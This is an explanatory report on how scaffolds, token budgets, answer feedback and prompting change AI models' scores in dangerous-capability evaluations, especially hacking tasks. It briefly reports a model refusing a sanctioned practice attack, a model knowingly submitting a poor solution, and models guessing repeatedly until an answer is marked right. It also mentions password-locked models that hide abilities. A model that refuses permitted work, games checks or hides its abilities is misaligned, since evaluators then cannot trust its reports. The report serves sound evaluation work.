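ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a player must work out the rules by trying moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two scaffolds. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows that the results vary with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

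| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scaffolds differ in how much of Astra's earlier work they keep. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations when space runs out.

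OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why this matters, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC's official scaffold kept the model's past moves and short notes about them but discarded its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. A model might discover on move 5 that a blue tile opens a door, lose that information by move 200, and start testing blue tiles again.

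When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together, so its result doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra provide independent evidence that the combination has a large effect.

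On the combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, so the improvement didn't come from using more of either per attempt.

ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness makes comparisons fair by giving every developer's model the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

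For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score is the relevant one. The Next Web notes that any developer can use the features in the Provider Adapter, and an attacker with access to the model could use them too. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have missed more than a third of what Astra could do. Outsiders can sometimes find such gains without the developer's help. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a scaffold that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level.

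### Experiments that found small effects

A common complaint about METR's time-horizon estimates is that professional products such as Claude Code and Codex would get much more out of the models than METR's own scaffolds. In February 2026 METR tested this by comparing Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex.

METR compared the scaffolds using bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew random samples from its results, recalculated the time horizon for each sample, and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may well have been better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

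METR looked for faults that could have lowered the commercial products' scores. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It also worried that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was running out of tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought extra prompting not to give up early could moderately improve the results. Codex and Claude Code may also suit other work better, because people usually supervise them and answer their questions. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have gained more from the scaffold, though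 METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev also found small differences in scores. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's scores differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, or four tasks. Only the largest difference was statistically significant, but a test with so few tasks could easily miss a moderate effect.

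One combination of model and scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens as another for each task it solved. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, and this was the same for both models. Goose runs mostly failed through bad reasoning, OpenHands runs failed while checking their work or by reaching the turn limit, and OpenCode runs failed by sitting idle until time ran out. A tester who saw only one scaffold could easily mistake its typical failure for a weakness of the model.

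*BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment-banking tasks, where changing the scaffold had a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time. When the token budget is tight, differences in token use also affect the score, because the scaffold that uses more tokens runs out first.

### Why the results differ

The largest gaps tend to appear when the model doesn't get information it needs. Astra lost its earlier reasoning in ARC's Standard harness, and o1 struggled to use METR's tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares scaffolds on computer tasks, describes a case from Zheng and colleagues in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to the test and 73.4% with the full connection. Faults like this can hide most of a model's ability. Once two scaffolds both show the model what it needs and run its commands properly, clever design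 usually adds less.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions about bias, truthfulness and similar properties. Putting the models in ReAct or a multi-agent scaffold changed their average safety score by less than 2 percentage points, but a scaffold that split each question into parts lowered it by 7.3 points. That scaffold usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed the question to its helper agents.

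The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. Gringras's questions fit into a single prompt, so a loop that remembers past actions adds little. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the model has to build up knowledge over hundreds of moves, and it does very badly if it forgets what it has learned. Tasks that test for dangerous autonomy or hacking are closer to these games, because an early discovery often becomes useful many steps later. A tester therefore can't assume that a scaffold with a small effect on short questions will also have a small effect on these tasks.

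The best scaffold also varies by model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a similar contrast in a test of banking rules. A small Qwen model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work, but in 82.1% when it had to search for the rules itself. One of the DeepSeek models did about equally well in every scaffold. The statistical evidence that scaffold effects differed between models was only suggestive, but an average over models would hide the gap in the Qwen model's scores, which a tester of that model needs to know about.

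A new scaffold can add little if the old one was already good. This probably partly explains why METR's result for Opus 4.5 differs from the result on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Code raised the same model's score by almost 10 points. METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that it had used for many earlier evaluations and that seemed to suit Opus 4.5. The SWE-bench Pro comparison started from a standard scaffold meant to serve all models equally. The two sets of tasks also differ, which may explain some of the gap.

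#### How testers count attempts

The measured effect of a scaffold can depend on whether testers average a model's attempts or take the best one. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, each with three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold shifted a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035, and its average score by up to 0.055. The scaffolds seemed to affect a model's reliability more than its best performance.

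Repeated attempts may not make up for a poor scaffold on very hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of attempts with one scaffold and 70% with another. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 87.5% with the first and 97.3% with the second, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 10. If the rates are 2% and 6%, three attempts give 5.9% and 16.9%, and the gap grows from 4 points to 11. Tests for dangerous abilities often include tasks that a model can only just do, where success rates are this low.

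#### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also raise a score by doing part of the task itself. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The test questions were about what characters in a story believe or want. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.91 without retraining. The model that wrote the scaffold had seen only 5% of the questions.

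Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into code and enforcing the correct answer format. Any fair test should enforce the format, because doing so removes a spurious failure. The gain from using code is harder to interpret. In one test, the scaffold turned the questions into fixed rules, and a program that follows such rules shows little about whether GPT-5.4-mini understands beliefs.

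The same problem could arise in the web-server task. If a tester writes a scaffold that recognises the login fault and supplies the exploit, the model will get the flag, but the tester has done the difficult part. Evaluators can decide whether such a success should count by asking who could have built the scaffold. A general tool for remembering past steps is available to anyone, including a novice attacker. A scaffold that already contains the exploit helps only people who have the skill the test is meant to measure.

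### What testers can do in a week

A week is too short to tune a scaffold thoroughly. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research, and gave the others less attention. Testers can save some of this time by preparing at least two scaffolds of different designs and trying them on public models before they get access to the unreleased model.

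When access begins, it makes sense to check first whether the model is missing information, since these faults can have the largest effects and may be fixable just by changing settings. The tester can ask the developer how its own products keep a model's reasoning, shorten long records and format tool calls, then verify the advice by running a few tasks with those settings on and off.

A small trial can then compare the scaffolds. Suppose the tester picks 15 tasks and makes two attempts at each with both ReAct and Triframe, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. This uses at most

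15 × 2 × 2 × 50 million = 3 billion tokens,

which takes 25 hours at 2 million tokens a minute. With 30 attempts per scaffold, the trial would probably reveal a gap as large as the 28 points that Starace found for Opus, but not the 8 points that Vats and Golev found. *What Does a Harness Buy?* recommends a further check, which is to run the same model in the same scaffold again with nothing changed. If two identical runs differ by 10 points, a 10-point gap between scaffolds tells the tester very little.

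The main run can use whichever scaffold did better in the trial, and the tester can spend any remaining tokens retrying failed tasks with the other one, since a success in either scaffold counts. At the rate above, however, a full pass over 71 tasks could take 6.2 days by itself, so the tester would have to cut tasks or attempts to fit in the trial and the retries. If neither scaffold does clearly better in the trial, the tester should use the one that uses fewer tokens, which leaves more for hard tasks.

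These retries make comparisons with older models unfair unless the older models get them too. Testers who want to know whether a new model is stronger than its predecessors can report a separate score from one fixed scaffold. Rankings sometimes change less than scores when the scaffold changes. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds in which the order of the models stayed stable while their scores shifted. But in METR's first results, o1 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a few changes to the scaffold moved it above.

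## How the token budget changes the score

Depending on the token budget, the same model can appear able to do two hours of skilled work or fourteen hours. On other tests, a much larger budget changes the score very little.

A tester with 50 million tokens for the web-server task can spend them on one attempt of 50 million (serial scaling) or on five attempts of 10 million (parallel scaling). In the long attempt, the model has enough tokens to map the server, try several faults and go back to correct mistakes. Starting afresh in each short attempt helps if the model tends to settle on a wrong idea early, but no attempt can build on an earlier one, so the model has to find the login page five times.

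A long attempt soon fills the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 steps, and the model has to stop. Because it rereads the whole record at each step, it has read about 20 million tokens by then, which is less than half of its budget.

Scaffolds get around this with compaction. When the record reaches a set length, the model summarizes the earlier steps and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. If this happens at 130,000 tokens and each summary takes up 10,000, the model can continue for about 720 steps before using 50 million tokens. However, each summary loses detail. The model might write that the login page seemed secure but leave out which inputs it tried, and it may then try them again.

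### Reading the score at every budget

Testers don't need a separate run for each budget they want to know about. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran models with large budgets and recorded the token count at which each attempt first succeeded. The attempt counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success from that point on. The average over all attempts gives a cumulative curve:

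S(*t*) = attempts that had succeeded by token *t* ÷ all attempts

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the web-server task, each capped at 50 million tokens. It gets the flag after 3 million tokens in one attempt, 8 million in another and 30 million in a third, and the other two attempts fail. The curve rises to 20% at 3 million tokens, 40% at 8 million and 60% at 30 million. A tester who set the cap at 10 million would report 40%.

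If the curve is still rising at the cap, the test probably stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 62% at 25 million tokens and 65% at 50 million, then g = 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when g is below 1, so this test stopped well short of a plateau. At the same pace, the model would reach 75% at 500 million tokens, though the pace could change.

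The threshold of 1 is strict. With 71 tasks and five attempts per task, one success adds 0.28 points. One success in the second half of the budget gives g = 0.94, which counts as weak growth, but two give 1.9, which is above the threshold. On a test with 12 tasks, one such success gives 5.5. So the formula is useful as a warning, but its exact value means little on a small test.

A flat curve can also mislead, because attempts may have ended before using their full budgets. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. When the model got no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks. Where those curves are flat at the right-hand end, it is partly because few attempts were still running. The models had stopped producing new answers, and a scaffold that prompted them to try a different approach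 might have made use of the remaining tokens.

### Long attempts at hacking tasks

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which tested whether the usual caps made models' hacking ability look weaker than it was. Each organisation ran part of its private set of cyber tasks on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method.

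About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester with a 10-million-token cap would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but they gained less and levelled off sooner. AISI says that extra budget rarely changed results until recently, because earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. A cap that was more than enough for the models of early 2025 may therefore be too small for later ones.

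The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The budget grew twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and raising the success rate by the same amount again would take a billion tokens per attempt. At the 2 million tokens a minute assumed earlier, one such attempt would last more than eight hours.

Costs were modest at 50 million tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550, which is small compared with the salaries of the people reading the transcripts. The developer's rate limits make an outside tester more likely to run out of time than money.

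AISI notes that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The study also covered only hacking, where a model can usually tell whether an attack worked.

### From hacking to mathematics and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the work to other subjects in June 2026. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added existing AISI results from two sets of hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. All the new runs used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with five attempts at each task under each condition.

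The five new benchmarks were FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria). For each, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow and measured how much the average score rose with a larger one. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

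| Benchmark | Top of usual budget range | Budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

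The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the token budget rose by only about a third. Relative to that increase, the score was climbing nearly as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold and scores hardly moved, so anyone testing medical advice with this setup can save the money a larger budget would cost.

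The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain. The results from AISI's capture-the-flag tasks are firmer because they cover 71 tasks. The scores of all ten models tested on them were still rising at 50 million tokens.

#### Two figures for software

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rising by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two accounts are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues start from larger budgets, 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their gains.

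Which starting point is fairer depends on what testers normally do. TerminalBench's published rules limit the time for each task, not the tokens, and the limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted the 3.3-hour limit to get 7.3 million tokens, but half of the tasks allow 15 minutes or less. The budget for a typical task is therefore probably much closer to 1 million tokens, so the blog post gives a better idea of what a standard test misses.

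Readers often can't work this out themselves. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

#### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what had improved between generations of models. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, to rule out a single lucky success. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on all but HealthBench they also solved those tasks more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but improved less consistently in this respect.

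A test with a small token budget is likely to miss many of the tasks that newer models can solve and older ones couldn't, because those tasks tend to be hard. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Why a cap hides the longest tasks first

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. On its hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon at the current frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

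Larger budgets also make progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The newest models gain the most from extra tokens, so a low cap lowers their scores more than those of older models.

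These estimates add to an existing concern about how fast AI cyber capability is advancing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and shortened it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had capped tokens at 2.5 million when it made the 4.7-month estimate, so it probably missed part of the true increase.

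#### Human time and tokens

Tasks that take people longer generally take models more tokens. AISI compared the two on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, using the cheapest successful run by any model on each task. It found a power law, a relationship of the form

tokens = *c* × (human time)ᵏ,

with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long would then need between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. Because AISI used the cheapest successes, wasteful runs can't fully explain the pattern.

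The exponent is uncertain. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the power law allows, since with *k* = 1 an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. *Think Fast* (2026), which compared models' time horizons with a similar measure in reasoning tokens, also found a steeper relationship, with a tenfold longer time horizon going with about 15 times as many tokens.

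Under any of these figures, a fixed token cap would cut off long tasks before short ones. The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. If the same rate held for other hacking tasks, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would rule out tasks that take a human more than about 1.7 hours, and a cap of 50 million would rule out those over about 33 hours.

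This rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a single task. Still, 1.7 hours is close to AISI's 2-hour horizon at the smaller budget, which suggests that tokens were the main limit on the models. At the larger budget the horizon is 14 hours, well below 33 hours, so lack of skill was probably stopping them more often. A tester who knew only the 2-hour figure could not have told whether tokens or skill was the main limit.

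*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest link between human ratings of a coding task's difficulty and the number of tokens models used on it, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Almost 7% of tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A low token cap will therefore cut off some short tasks as well as long ones.

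#### An independent estimate

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals to measure AI models' hacking horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

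Some of that increase may have come from retrying, since a model that fails once will sometimes succeed on a second attempt with the same budget. A fairer comparison would also rerun the failures at 2 million tokens. Still, the increase is more than threefold and is in the same direction as AISI's.

### When more tokens make little difference

The best counterexample is METR's experiment with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the time horizon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains that the check was prompted by a curve much like those of McFadyen and colleagues, which counted every unfinished run as a failure. The curve for this combination had not clearly levelled off, so the test seemed to have stopped too early.

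One possible explanation is that the model adjusts its pace to its budget. METR's scaffold showed the model how many tokens it had left. METR notes that an agent with too few tokens might "panic" and submit many solutions at the end, which would push up the curve just before the cap. A model that paces itself could produce the same rise whether the cap is 8 million or 32 million tokens. A rising curve is therefore a good reason to rerun some tasks with a larger budget to find out whether the extra tokens help.

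The subject of the tasks may also matter. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings apply to all software work. METR's experiment also used only one model, from November 2025, while AISI found the largest gains in newer models.

Larger budgets don't always raise scores on cybersecurity tasks either. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found that giving agents 60 minutes instead of 30 raised their success rate substantially, but extending the limit to 90 minutes added less. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench's hacking challenges but brought no meaningful gain on a test of defensive security work.

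AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. In the web-server task, the server's replies show the model whether an attack is making progress, so it can use the next million tokens to try another approach. A model giving medical advice gets no such feedback, so if it misjudges a patient's symptoms, it may use the extra tokens to defend the mistake.

### One long attempt or several short ones

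McFadyen and colleagues used their runs to compare one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. On the mathematics, software and command-line tasks, ten short attempts scored higher than one long attempt only when the total budget was close to the cap.

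The newest models gained the least from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A team that chose many short attempts when models were weaker may now be getting less from its budget than it could.

#### When a long attempt slows down

A single attempt can also be too long. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems with no perfect answer, such as packing shapes tightly. They compared progress within one session to what independent attempts would achieve.

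If one group contains *n* independent attempts of equal quality and another contains *m*, each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first group therefore contains the best attempt with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). With ten attempts against one, the larger group contains the best attempt 10 times in 11, whatever the task.

Several of the agents beat this standard early in a session, when they were learning from their own mistakes. Their gains then slowed, and by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it in the combined results. Beyond that point, the agents would have used their tokens better by starting again.

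On one packing problem, the model Kimi K2.7 reached this point at 38 million tokens, so Liu and colleagues predicted that dividing 100 million tokens into three sessions would work best. Three sessions beat the other splits they tried. By their ratings, three sessions would beat one long session about 82% of the time and ten short ones about 89% of the time. They suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and becomes less able to abandon it as its record grows.

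These problems give partial credit, while a capture-the-flag task is all or nothing, so the 38-million figure won't carry over to hacking, but the general pattern may well carry over. Suppose a tester has 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. Ten attempts at 10 million each would almost certainly all fail, since no model has finished with fewer than 30 million. Three attempts at 33 million would each have some chance, and a model that took a wrong turn in one could avoid it in the next.

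Starting again may not help if the model keeps making the same mistake. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the agent mostly failed again on tasks it had already failed once if it got no guidance. Giving it feedback from the failed run raised its success rate on those tasks by 5 to 7 percentage points. A tester can similarly give each new attempt a short note on what went wrong before, though the attempts are then no longer independent.

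### Telling the model whether it is right

Some of the gains from large budgets depend on the feedback the model receives after submitting an answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition the scaffold returned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

Letting the model submit repeatedly made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. It raised the success rate by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. With that feedback, a model can keep trying answers until one is marked right. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, where the model could have worked through the options.

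The condition without feedback also overstates the model's performance. An attempt counted as solved if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In real use, someone would have to pick out the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

For hacking, telling the model whether each attempt worked is often realistic. An attacker on a real server can keep trying, and knows an attack has worked as soon as the administrator's file opens. The test is less realistic if the real system locks the attacker out or raises an alarm after a few failures. In biology, feedback may take weeks, as the laboratory trial showed, so a model that needs to be told whether each answer is right would be much less useful to a novice. Testers therefore need to decide what feedback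 the person they are worried about would get, and give the model only that feedback.

### Using cost to choose a budget

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this figure is high because almost no attempts succeed. Raising the budget lowers it as more attempts finish. Eventually it rises again, because most of the attempts still running have made a fatal mistake or met a problem the model can't solve. AISI found this dip in its own data and in Irregular's.

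Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard version of the web-server task, at 20 cents per million tokens. Five succeed, after 8, 12, 15, 18 and 45 million tokens, and the other five never succeed.

| Token cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | $10.00 | None |
| 10 million | 1 | $19.60 | $19.60 |
| 20 million | 4 | $34.60 | $8.65 |
| 50 million | 5 | $69.60 | $13.92 |

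The cost is lowest with a cap of 20 million tokens. AISI suggests that evaluators look for this low point so that they can find most of a model's ability without overspending. This makes sense for estimating how cheaply a criminal could break into many ordinary servers, but it works less well for a capability threshold. Someone who wants to get into one valuable server would gladly pay $13.92, and a tester who stopped at 20 million tokens would report a success rate of 40% instead of 50%.

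The method also doesn't work for a task the model has never solved, because the number of successes is zero. Testers looking for dangerous abilities often care most about these tasks. A practical compromise is to use the cheapest cap for most tasks and save the largest budget for a few hard ones where a success would change the conclusion.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve new tasks. It also hopes to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. Until such forecasts prove reliable, only a large run gives direct evidence of what a model does with a large budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross some capability thresholds.

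### When the tasks run out

A larger budget can only reveal an ability if the test includes tasks that need it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR measured how long people actually took for just five of those 31, and the other times are estimates.

The newest models can complete all but a few of the 228 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set. If a model can do every task up to that length, a tester would learn little more by giving it even a billion tokens, because the set contains almost no harder tasks.

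The shortage also makes lower estimates less precise. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction and get wider as models approach the top of the task set. Adding long tasks helps. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

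Long tasks are slow to make because someone has to time skilled people doing them, and a 16-hour task takes one person two working days. Some of those people will fail, and METR uses only the times of those who succeed. The model the tasks are meant to test may be out of date before enough people have finished. Epoch's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, shows that much longer tasks are possible. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

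A set of longer tasks would also put more pressure on the testing window. At the rate suggested by The Last Ones, a task that takes a person 40 hours would need at least 60 million tokens per attempt. METR makes six attempts at each task, so 30 such tasks would need

30 × 6 × 60 million = 10.8 billion tokens.

At 2 million tokens a minute, that is 3.75 days of continuous use, almost the whole of a four-day testing window.

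## Prompting, fine-tuning and model access: the work of elicitation

After picking a scaffold and a token budget, testers still have to find out how to get good work from the model. They rewrite prompts, repair tools, supply worked examples, have the model write several answers and pick one, or train it further. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

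In the web-server task, a first attempt might end at once because the model refuses to attack anything, so the tester adds a line explaining that the server is a practice machine. Next, a faulty tool strips the quotation marks from the model's requests, which breaks every exploit until the tester repairs the tool. The model then finds the login fault but stops to write advice for a human reader. The tester adds a worked example, in which someone solves a different challenge from start to finish, to demonstrate that the task includes carrying on and submitting a flag. If the model keeps choosing poor exploits, the tester can have it write five and rate them. If none of this is enough, the tester can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples, such as successful attempts at similar tasks.

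A prompt, like a scaffold, can do too much of the task for the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability only if a prompt can bring it out without supplying it. In the web server test, a tester can reasonably tell the model to check every input field, but should not say which one is faulty.

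### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines turn this trial and error into a procedure. The tester starts with basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, formats its tool calls correctly and makes a reasonable attempt at the goal. In these respects it should do no worse than earlier models. Four steps follow:

1. Run the model on practice tasks and identify the main causes of failure.
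2. Fix every spurious failure, and try to reduce the real ones with training or a better scaffold.
3. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and every major cause has had attention. The tester can also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the model on the scored tasks, correct any spurious failures that turn up there, and leave the real ones as failures.

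The score therefore depends on how the tester classifies the failures. METR treats a bad habit as spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and it keeps happening in the same direction. For example, one line in the prompt might stop a model from always giving up with half its tokens left. If a model sometimes plans for too many tokens and sometimes for too few, METR counts this as a real failure because it shows poor judgement.

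Suppose the model gets the flag in 8 of 20 scored tasks, and the tester judges 5 of the 12 failures to be spurious. The raw score is 40%, or 65% if those five count as successes. If the tester instead fixes the problems and reruns those five tasks, and two succeed (the same rate as in METR's small experiment with GPT-4o), the score is 50%. Counting all five as successes is quicker and less likely to miss a danger, but it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong in those runs.

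A developer could use this discretion to make its own model look harmless, so METR treats it as a sign of manipulation if excluding or rerunning attempts makes the total score much lower.

The tester also has to allow for improvements it didn't find. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what the model might do with more elicitation. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score. METR could hardly have made this declaration after its ten days with o1-preview, when the score was still rising.

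### Telling a real gain from a false one

A tester who tries many prompts will find one that scores well by luck. Suppose a tester tries eight prompts that differ only in wording, running each once on the same 20 hacking tasks, and the model has a 40% chance of solving any task with any prompt. The model will solve about eight tasks with a typical prompt, but about 11 on average with the best of the eight. If the tester reports the best prompt's score, they will put the model's success rate at about 55%, which is 15 points too high. On 20 new tasks, the model will solve only about eight with that same prompt.

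The false gain can be larger if the tester rewrites the prompt after reading the failed attempts. A hint to look in the temporary folder might let the model solve three more of the 20 tasks without helping on any others.

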